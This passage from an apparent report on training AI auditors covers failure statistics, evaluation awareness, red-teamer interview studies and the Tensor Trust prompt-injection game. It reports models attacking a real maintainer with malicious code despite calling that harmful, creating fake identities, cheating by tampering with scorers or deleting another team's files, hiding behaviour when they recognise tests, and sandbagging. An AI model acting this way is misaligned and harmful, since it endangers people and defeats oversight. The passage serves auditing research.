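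That figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 500 tries have a $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%, chance of exposing it.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to find out how much a clean record proves. The highest failure rate that would still produce $n$ clean runs 5% of the time is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

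$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 50 clean runs, the model could still be failing in up to 5.8% of runs, or about one in 17, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

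A single failure leaves almost as much uncertainty, because one failure in 50 runs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 9.

People can also learn false cues by chance. Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs, and a red teamer who has just seen a failure changes one word of the prompt and tries again. Even if the word makes no difference, the new run has an 80% chance of not failing, and the red teamer may conclude that the change worked. If the change had cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the red teamer would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of confirming it by the usual statistical standard. Someone working by hand will rarely do that many, but an automated auditor can.

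None of this makes the cues invalid. As in poker, people can still learn from them if they think in rates rather than single outcomes.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, but repeated tries of one prompt often aren't a fair sample of a model's behavior. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on only 86% of the families on average.

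The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. In four tries, it got all four right 97.5% of the time and at least one right 97.9% of the time. Its answers were therefore mixed only 0.4% of the time, and repeating a question revealed almost nothing new. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave mixed answers 31% of the time. Running one prompt fifty times may therefore be enough to estimate how often a model fails on that prompt, but it can't replace testing fifty different prompts.

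### What people expect from one answer

Nobody can try every prompt, so people generalize from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of tasks, including law, mathematics and literature.

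For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they followed patterns consistent enough for a small language model to predict. But the AI models' abilities didn't follow the same patterns. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics. It will then make more mistakes than a weaker model that can do only arithmetic and that people trust only with arithmetic.

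The survey found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident in the models. Those models are now obsolete, and the participants were members of the public rather than auditors.

Kelly and colleagues provide newer evidence that different questions are hard for models and for people. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions without tools. They were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). The 18 models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the two groups didn't answer exactly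 the same questions and the researchers chose every question because some model had failed it. Still, a tester who assumes that a model can do whatever people find easy will look for failures in the wrong places.

A model's result on one question was also a poor guide to its result on a near copy. When one of the 12 best models gave any wrong answers in a family of four variants, they usually all came from a single variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

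But the failures did follow patterns. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, many involving objects that overlapped or were partly hidden. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. These patterns differ from the ones people expect, but someone who sees the correct answers can probably learn them.

#### What a model says and what it does

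Expectations about conduct can also mislead an auditor. When a person admits that an act would hurt someone, that is usually at least weak evidence that they will hold back. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was true of the model in the AISI incident. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

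After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between what models said and did depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Auditors who interview a model about its values should therefore give its answers little weight when predicting what it will do in a long task.

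The models' written reasoning was only partly useful as a source of cues. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the transcripts with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm, so an auditor who searched only for such reasoning would miss many attacks. The reasoning could also make an attack look acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

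Two features of the transcripts look more useful. First, the researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary carelessness should also produce some mistakes that support the opposite conclusion.

The other possible cue is the reason a model gives for stopping. In a separate set of simulated tests, neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models that stop for practical reasons might attack more often where attacking is easier. The researchers already knew who the maintainer was when they identified these features, so it is unclear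 whether an auditor without that knowledge would notice them. It is also unclear whether the features would predict misbehavior in other models.

### Different models and new versions

A cue that works for one model may be of little use for another. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

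Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who reads 20 typical transcripts from each would see Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat about a dozen times, but would have only a 15% chance of seeing GPT-6.2 Astra cheat at all. Knowing the developer doesn't help much to predict how often a model cheats, because another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

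Success on a hard task is also an ambiguous cue, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of showing the ability the test was supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

Developers also replace models quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out between those dates. One model they had used to select the questions was no longer available, and requests for it went to its successor.

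Nobody seems to have measured how long an auditor's cues for deception or sabotage stay accurate, but several studies have measured related changes. In AISI's simulated tests, models worked on 100 cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) counted how often coding agents met a requirement involving Docker, a tool for packaging software, without correction.

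| What researchers measured | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to deliver malicious code, Anthropic | Mythos 5: 60% | Mythos 5.1: 0.3% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Attempts to deliver malicious code, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| First-try success with Docker | 19% | 75% | *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* |
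| One experienced reader's detection of AI-written articles | GPT-4o: 87% | o1-Pro: 17% | Russell and colleagues |

The two developers' newer models changed in opposite directions, so an auditor can't assume that a new version will be either safer or less safe than the last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers, and overstepped more often than either of the two earlier OpenAI models. In the coding study, the typical failure changed along with the success rate. At first agents mostly failed at building the software package, and later at installing its components. The models' overall scores differed by less than a point, because agents got most of the credit for a requirement if they fixed their mistakes. Someone who followed only those scores would have missed the change in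 which failures to look for.

The reader in the last row of the table kept trusting a cue after it had stopped working. This reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in the first three rounds. Then OpenAI released o1-Pro, which used more contractions and slang. The reader took informality as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of the new model's articles. When the researchers instructed o1-Pro to avoid the known signs of AI writing, the reader caught none. The other four readers, who relied on different cues, still caught at least 90% of the o1-Pro articles and 87% of those written under that instruction. They became less confident, which was reasonable because the task had become harder.

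Some patterns also outlast the models in which people first found them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had failed, and 385 of the 544 questions still drew a wrong answer from at least one of the 18 models they tested later. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant of a question. So experience with old models is probably of some use, especially to an auditor who uses many cues and retests them on each new version.

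### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can change how a model behaves, so what auditors observe may partly be a reaction to the audit. The other changes would matter less if auditors could observe each new model in its normal state. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms of recognition that bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in the real world, because it expects no real harm, while a model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may misbehave less.

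The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could mean that the later model has better aims, or just that it is better at spotting the test. In the simulated challenges, only 2% of samples from Mythos 5 included any suggestion that its conduct might be being tested. Such suggestions were far more common in samples from Anthropic's later models, and the researchers couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better aims. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

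An auditor can use the earlier formula to estimate how much evidence is lost. Suppose the auditor has 50 clean runs, and in 40 of them the model wrote that it might be in a test. If the auditor counts only the other ten, the highest failure rate consistent with the record rises from 5.8% to 26%. Even the 26% figure assumes that the model always writes down its suspicions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its own reasoning. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition during the task could be anywhere between the two figures.

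GPT-6 Astra illustrates the opposite bias. In 89% of its transcripts, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may be higher than it would be on a real network. The researchers left the model out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Bad behavior should still be taken seriously when a model says that nothing is real, because the model may be wrong. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated, but they were real. AISI's researchers recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior should count for less when a model suspects a test, since the suspicion could be the reason for it.

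This asymmetry also affects what auditors learn. If each new model is better at recognizing tests, auditors will see fewer failures whether or not the models have become safer, and may come to treat calm, scrupulous transcripts as a sign of good aims. That would be a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, because the cue would seem valid in every test and fail only after deployment. A model that recognizes a test could also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, so weak performance is no more reliable a cue than good conduct. To find out whether a cue still works, auditors need cases in which someone knows the truth about the model and the model hasn't recognized the test.

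## How red teamers learn now, and what feedback they get

Kahneman and Klein argue that people can trust their intuition only if they have both valid cues and practice with quick, clear feedback. Three interview studies describe how people who attack AI systems learn, and records from an online game show how players respond when they see the result of every attack against them. This evidence is direct but mostly about attacking. Nobody seems to have published a similar record of how model auditors learn. The best guide to the feedback auditors get is an argument two psychologists made in 1978 about other kinds of judgment, and an experiment in which ordinary readers tried to recognize AI-written text.

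### Trial, error and borrowed examples

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They began with the people most active in online discussions of how to make models misbehave, and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Because people can't always put what they know into words, the researchers also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the interview.

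The participants described working by trial and error. One participant would start with a passing question about what a model might do and get stuck for an hour or two trying variations. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Red teamers also borrowed heavily from each other, copying and adapting successes that others posted on Twitter, Reddit and other sites. One participant thought the whole activity consisted of about a dozen people on Twitter working over the same ideas together, like improvising actors. Even professionals learned this way. One said their team first tried an academic framework, then started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

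Inie and colleagues call the participants' attitude an "alchemist mindset," meaning they mixed things together without knowing why the result worked. One participant rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what their tools do, and compared the techniques to a pile of unlabeled powders and potions. The same person thought this attitude kept people honest about how little they understood. But someone who doesn't expect an explanation has little reason to test one, and may keep believing in cues learned by chance.

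Some participants nevertheless trusted their intuition. One said that much of the skill lay in snap judgments about which techniques would work. Most participants couldn't have checked such a claim because they kept no organized record of their prompts or the models' outputs, though many thought they should. Someone who doesn't write down failed attempts can't work out how often their hunches were right, and will probably remember the successes better. Another participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, said yes and couldn't recall ever failing. That may have been accurate, since the models of the time were easy to break, but selective memory could also explain the answer.

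These attackers also judged their own results. They chose the goal and stopped when the output seemed good enough. A few had a better way to check, because they wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves and so knew what it was supposed to keep secret. One of them told the model never to reveal a certain answer and then attacked it. Because the participant knew the answer, they could be certain whether the attack had worked.

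### Learning inside an organization

People who red team for an employer also get feedback from colleagues and managers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the product, and four mentioned tests just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes. One interviewee recalled that by the fifth day of a test, the boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Another was on a team that managed to pause the sensors of an AI weather forecasting system. The team's first findings, some invented weather disasters, had amused the leaders, who thought of using them for publicity. But when the team exposed a flaw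 in the system's basic design, the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. These red teamers got prompt and forceful feedback, but it depended on how inconvenient their findings were rather than on whether the findings were correct.

Managers can also narrow what people practice on. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only the words on it. Feedback on such a task is quick and clear, because testers only have to check whether the chatbot uses a forbidden word. But they get practice only at finding harms that somebody has already listed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe an experiment in which a diagnostic checklist for cars had a similar effect. The list looked so complete that both novices and experienced mechanics overlooked possible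 causes missing from it.

Another manager went to the opposite extreme and told red teamers to use their imaginations and avoid any strategy already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. Red teamers who never retry an attack on a new version can't learn which of their old lessons still apply.

Many of the teams were also small and junior. In one project, 17 senior engineers defended against six junior red teamers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Beginners on such teams probably have few experienced colleagues to correct them.

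### Uncertainty about what counts as success

Attackers can learn from an outcome only if they can tell what it was, and the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) often couldn't. All of them create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke unsafe output, and 15 were PhD students.

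Some of the interviewees' difficulties came from the models. An attack might work once and then fail, or a model might refuse a request and then fulfill it in the same answer. Other difficulties came from deciding what counts as harmful. If a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional steps that wouldn't work, a red teamer could call the response harmful because the model engaged with the request, or harmless because nobody could use the answer. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used dataset because they disagreed with the labels. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in their home country.

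The interviewees' datasets were also often too large for people to grade. One interviewee had organized a competition that produced more than 2 million chats. Many interviewees therefore used AI models or simpler programs as graders. One combined three graders, including one that only searched for harmful words and another that could give the same prompt different scores. A different interviewee warned that researchers rely on these graders without examining closely enough how good they are. Only eight of the 22 interviewees reported that people checked any of the results.

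Most of this practice also involves short exchanges. Nineteen interviewees worked only with single prompts and replies, so they got little experience of conversations where a model goes wrong gradually.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to find out how people say they learn and why they work as they do. Alvarado Garcia's team chose them partly because outsiders can rarely watch red teaming, since companies do it in private and academics keep their projects confidential until publication. The researchers read each interviewee's published papers and datasets beforehand to keep the conversations focused on work the person had actually done.

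None of the three research teams gave its interviewees cases with known answers, so the 67 interviews contain no measurement of accuracy. Someone who has learned superstitions can say they have developed an intuition just as sincerely as someone who has learned real cues. The interviewees may also be unusual. Inie and colleagues looked for the most visible attackers, who are likely to be the ones with successes to show. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, and only three of the 22 who accepted worked in industry.

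### A game that scores every attack

An online game called Tensor Trust records what attackers do, so researchers don't have to rely on what attackers remember. Researchers launched it in 2023 to study how people use text to make an AI model ignore its instructions. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by an AI model, and writes the instructions for when the model should let someone in. Other players attack the account by sending the model text. An attack succeeds only if the model replies "access granted" and nothing else. The attacker then takes 5% or 10% of the account's balance. If the attack fails, the defender earns a small reward.

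The game also keeps a history of every attack on each player's account, including the attack's full text, the model's reply, whether the attack succeeded and how much money it took. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used this record to find out whether players learn from the attacks they receive. They analyzed all 563,349 attacks in the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 of these were against other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were players' tests of their own defenses or experiments in a practice area.

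#### How the researchers matched the attacks

Active players both receive and send more attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure learning simply by comparing players who had received many attacks with players who had received few. Any difference could have come from enthusiasm rather than learning.

The researchers compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Whenever a player received an attack for the first time, the researchers picked up to five other texts that had circulated in the previous 24 hours. Other players had sent these texts to accounts with similar balances and the same AI model. The player had never used them and didn't receive them in the next two weeks. The researchers then checked which of the texts the player sent to someone else within seven days. Because the same player could have sent either kind of text, the player's skill and activity can't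 explain a difference in how often each kind was sent.

| Text | Share that the player used against others within a week |
|---|---|
| Received; broke the player's defense | 10.0% |
| Received; made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| Received; near-miss | 1.0% |
| Received; failed | 0.72% |
| Matched; never received | 0.03% |

Part of the gap between 10.0% and 0.03% is unsurprising. Within the game, players could read other people's attacks only in their own attack history, so they had little chance to copy a text they had never received. Differences among the received attacks are more informative about learning. The same text often broke one player's defense and failed against another's. Chen and colleagues compared such cases, controlling for the defense and the sender. A success made reuse 7.3 percentage points more likely than a failure did, so players were responding to the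 result as well as the wording.

#### Near-misses and clear scoring

The game counted a reply as a failure if it began with "access granted" but then went on, for instance with an offer of help. A research assistant who didn't know what the study was about read 104 of these near-misses and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. But players reused the prompts that produced near-misses about as rarely as those that produced other failures. The adjusted difference was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

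Players also chose well when one attacker had produced both a near-miss and a successful text. After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the next hour, almost always with a different text. In those cases, players later reused the successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time.

Clear scoring probably made this possible. Without the game's strict rule, many players would have mistaken near-misses for successes and copied attacks that didn't work. People who build red-teaming datasets have the same trouble judging success when a model refuses and complies in the same answer. This explanation is an inference, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a version of the game without scores.

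Players may still have learned something from near-misses. They used reworded versions of near-misses about as often as reworded versions of successful attacks, perhaps because they recognized a good idea that needed more work.

#### Better defenses

Players used the same record to repair their defenses. The researchers followed 12,531 cases in which a new kind of attack broke through a player's defense. The owner came back within a week in only 27% of them. Owners who came back changed their defense 78% of the time and tried the attack against their own account 42% of the time.

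The players' changes to their defenses seem to have worked. Near-copies of the original attack succeeded against the player 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterward. Their success rate against other players stayed at about 25%, so the attacks hadn't simply gone out of date. Because these figures combine different cases before and after the change, a stricter comparison uses only the 203 cases in which near-copies reached both the player and other players in both periods. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the player than against the others (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). Players decided when to change their defenses and attackers decided whether to return, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

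#### How much the players learned

Chen and colleagues call reuse a trace of learning rather than learning itself. Players can copy a successful attack without understanding why it worked, and 64% of the reused texts were exact copies of the original. Nobody asked the players to predict which attacks would succeed, so we can't tell from the records whether their judgment became accurate or calibrated. The players were also competing for virtual money against models from 2023.

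Copying was still useful. Texts that players had received before they first used them succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for original texts. The received texts made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful break-ins.

The benefit went mostly to people who were already practicing. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to imitate a successful attack than a failed one. For those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. This suggests that feedback does little for red teamers who can't act on it soon.

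### The misses that never come back

Players of the game Tensor Trust soon find out when they have overlooked a weakness, because they lose in-game money and can read the attack that exploited it. Auditors who overlook an unsafe transcript usually don't find out unless the model later causes harm and somebody traces it back to what they missed.

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth explained how this kind of silence makes people overconfident in their own judgment, even when research has found it to be poor. They argued that people's decisions determine which outcomes they see. A hiring manager, for example, never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. People then judge themselves by how often their choices turn out well, and each success adds to their confidence. But their success rate can be high even if they choose badly, because it also depends on how many of the candidates were good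 to begin with.

The same argument applies to auditing. Suppose an auditor reads 200 transcripts, of which 20 are unsafe. The auditor flags 30, and colleagues check those 30 and find 12 unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Does the auditor learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| Not flagged | 8 | 162 | No |

The auditor learns that 12 of the 30 flags, or 40%, were right. Sensitivity is 12 of 20, or 60%, and the false-positive rate is 18 of 180, or 10%, but the auditor can't calculate either because both require numbers from the bottom row.

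The missing row matters a great deal. The auditor would get exactly the same feedback if there were many more unsafe transcripts in the pile:

| Unsafe transcripts among the 200 | Flags that were right | Misses | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 of 30 | 8 | 60% | 10% |
| 60 | 12 of 30 | 48 | 20% | 13% |
| 80 | 12 of 30 | 68 | 15% | 15% |

In the last row, the auditor flags unsafe and harmless transcripts at the same rate, so picking 30 transcripts at random would work just as well. A skilled auditor and an unskilled one can therefore have the same experience at work.

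One-sided feedback can also make an auditor worse. Suppose colleagues complain about the 18 false alarms, so the auditor flags only the ten most blatant transcripts in the next, similar pile, and nine of them are unsafe. The share of correct flags has risen from 40% to 90%, but the auditor now misses 11 unsafe transcripts instead of 8, and sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 45%. Because the feedback covers only false alarms, the auditor appears to have improved, and more practice with the same feedback would strengthen the habit of flagging too few transcripts.

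A second person can partly remedy this by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor didn't flag. If they read a fifth of the 170, the sample has an 84% chance of including at least one of the eight misses. Multiplying the number of misses they find by five gives a rough estimate of the total. This works only if the second reader notices what the first one overlooked, and it can't uncover an aim that left no trace in any transcript. Auditors also have to think to ask for a second reader. In their 1981 review, Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments in which people tended not to look for information that could prove them wrong.

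### Mistaken graders and early fixes

The example assumes that the colleagues judge all 30 flagged transcripts correctly. Suppose instead that an AI grader confirms 9 of the 12 unsafe ones and mistakenly confirms 6 of the 18 harmless ones. The auditor then hears that 15 of the 30 flags were right, when only 12 were. The grader is wrong about nine transcripts, missing three real problems and confirming six false ones. Human graders also make mistakes and often disagree with each other.

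Random grading mistakes would mainly slow an auditor's learning. It is worse if the grader and the auditor rely on the same misleading cue. For example, if an auditor flags transcripts because they contain alarming words, a grader that searches for harmful words, like the one in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews, will keep confirming those flags. The auditor will become more certain of a cue that may be worthless.

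If a developer retrains a model after an auditor reports a problem, the auditor may not learn whether their larger judgment was right, even if the finding itself was correct. For example, an auditor might warn that a coding model will delete users' files, and after the retraining no files disappear. The warning may have prevented the deletions or may have been wrong from the start, but the auditor will probably remember it as a success either way.

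Developers could reduce this problem by keeping a copy of the model from before the fix and running it in a simulation. Similarly, Tensor Trust players could try an attack they had received on their own revised defense. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, so the simulation's result would be less conclusive than a score in the game.

### What immediate feedback does to confidence

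*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when people find out immediately whether they were right. The researchers recruited 254 native Czech speakers, who each read 17 randomly chosen pairs of passages about 100 words long. For each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o continue a human-written text from partway through, then took one passage from its continuation and the other from the author's own, so the two had similar topics and styles. Participants said which passage a person had written, how confident they were and which was easier to read.

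The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, and the other learned only their overall result at the end. Neither group got advice about what to look for, so any improvement had to come from cues the participants found themselves, perhaps without being able to name them.

The participants who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to when they were right. Many people started with false ideas about how AI models write, such as that their style would be rigid, and the feedback helped correct them. Feedback was assigned at random, so it is a much more likely cause of the improvement than any difference in talent.

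People in the group without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback largely removed this pattern. A false idea about AI writing can make a wrong answer seem obvious, and nothing in the task reveals the error.

Better calibration is useful even to people who stay inaccurate. An auditor who has learned that they can't distinguish sandbagging from real inability knows to ask for another test instead of relying on their impression.

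Milička and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment that compared three kinds of brief training in recognizing AI-written text. One gave people instructions about which cues to use, and the other two also showed them texts whose origin they knew. All three seemed to help somewhat, but only training with examples had a statistically significant effect. Written advice may therefore be a poor substitute for cases with known answers.

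The participants in the Czech experiment had a much easier learning environment than auditors do. Half of the passages were AI-written, while unsafe transcripts may be rare. The feedback was always correct and covered every answer. An auditor who flags 30 of 200 transcripts, and gets feedback only on those, has 15% of their verdicts checked and doesn't find out which unsafe transcripts they missed. The experiment also took only one session, unlike some trials of feedback in medicine, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

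## Years of experience compared with structured practice

The Czech readers improved within one session because they learned the truth after every answer. Most professionals learn over years on the job, and employers tend to assume that experience brings skill. AI red teaming is too young to test that assumption, so the evidence here comes from medicine, psychotherapy and computer security, which have longer records. These are different kinds of work, though searching software for security flaws is fairly close to what an auditor does.

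### Doctors with more years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. The articles contained 62 evaluations.

| As years in practice increase, performance is | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| worse on every outcome | 32 |
| worse on some outcomes, unchanged on others | 13 |
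| better at first, then worse | 2 |
| unchanged | 13 |
| better on some outcomes, unchanged on others | 1 |
| better on every outcome | 1 |

The pattern was clearest for knowledge, where doctors with fewer years in practice did better in all 12 studies. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments help patients survive a heart attack and less likely to believe in treatments that research had disproved. The older doctors had probably learned those treatments when they were standard and continued to believe in them.

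A survey of 278 psychiatrists comes closer to testing judgment. The odds that a psychiatrist correctly diagnosed depression fell by 41% for every extra ten years of age or practice. In a study of 39,007 people hospitalized with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the standard error was 0.27%, which puts the result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

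Choudhry's team counted results instead of averaging them because the studies used different measures, so the count shows the direction of the trend but not its size. Most of the evidence also compares older doctors with younger ones, who trained in a different era, so it can't show that any individual doctor got worse. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors may have better judgment in complex cases, which nobody had rigorously assessed. The review is good evidence that years in practice don't keep knowledge current, but weaker evidence about intuition.

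### Therapists followed over time

Following the same people for years avoids comparing people from different generations. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Simon Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists at a university counseling center for an average of nearly five years. (A different Goldberg built formulas from psychologists' ratings.) Before each session, the therapists' 6,591 patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The researchers measured how much each patient's score improved between the first and last questionnaires.

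The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. That figure fell by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021) with each year of a therapist's experience. This tiny decline is equivalent to one fewer success among 148 patients. It remained when the researchers counted patients seen instead of years, and when they allowed for how ill the patients were at the start. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a replication database, lists one replication of the study, from 2022, which largely found no link between experience and results.

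The therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients. The odds that someone would quit after one or two sessions fell by about 2% a year. Perhaps this is because it is easier to notice that a patient has stopped coming than that one has attended for months without getting better.

Some therapists may also have improved at treating patients, since 67 of the 170 had an upward trend. But half had 19 or fewer patients in the data, and with so few, many would show an upward trend by luck.

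This result suggests that access to feedback isn't enough, since the therapists could look up their patients' scores at any time and use them as they saw fit. But a poor score doesn't show which of a therapist's choices was wrong, and nobody required the therapists to work on the problems the scores revealed.

A companion study by some of the same researchers studied an agency that did require something like this. The agency tracked every patient's results, had therapists discuss them with consultants, and encouraged deliberate practice on weak points. Over seven years, 153 therapists treated 5,128 patients, and their results improved by about 0.034 standard deviations a year. If both trends continued for a decade, a therapist at the agency would gain 0.34 standard deviations and one at the counseling center would lose 0.12. However, the agency had no comparison group, so the improvement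 could have had another cause.

### People who search software for flaws

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to read the code of a small web application that contained seven known vulnerabilities. Some of these would let an attacker send commands to the database through an ordinary form. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate.

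With only 30 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.36 would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from experience. But it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this application.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they report things. Someone who flags every suspicious line will catch more flaws and raise more false alarms without being any better at distinguishing flawed code from sound code. Ranking these developers by the number of real flaws they found would partly reward a willingness to report on weak evidence.

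Another experiment suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the difficulty. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review code that failed to check what users typed into it. They then told participants what kind of flaw to look for and had them review the code again. Many still couldn't find the flaw. But the prompt helped, so some participants had the knowledge and hadn't thought to use it.

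In 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 hackers and software testers. The two groups searched for flaws in much the same way, but hackers had usually seen a wider variety of programs and flaws. Interviewees said they learned from their jobs, hacking exercises, online communities and other people's bug reports. The study relied on their recollections and did not test their skill, but it fits the experiments in that interviewees emphasized the variety of what they had seen more than their years of experience.

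### What structured practice consists of

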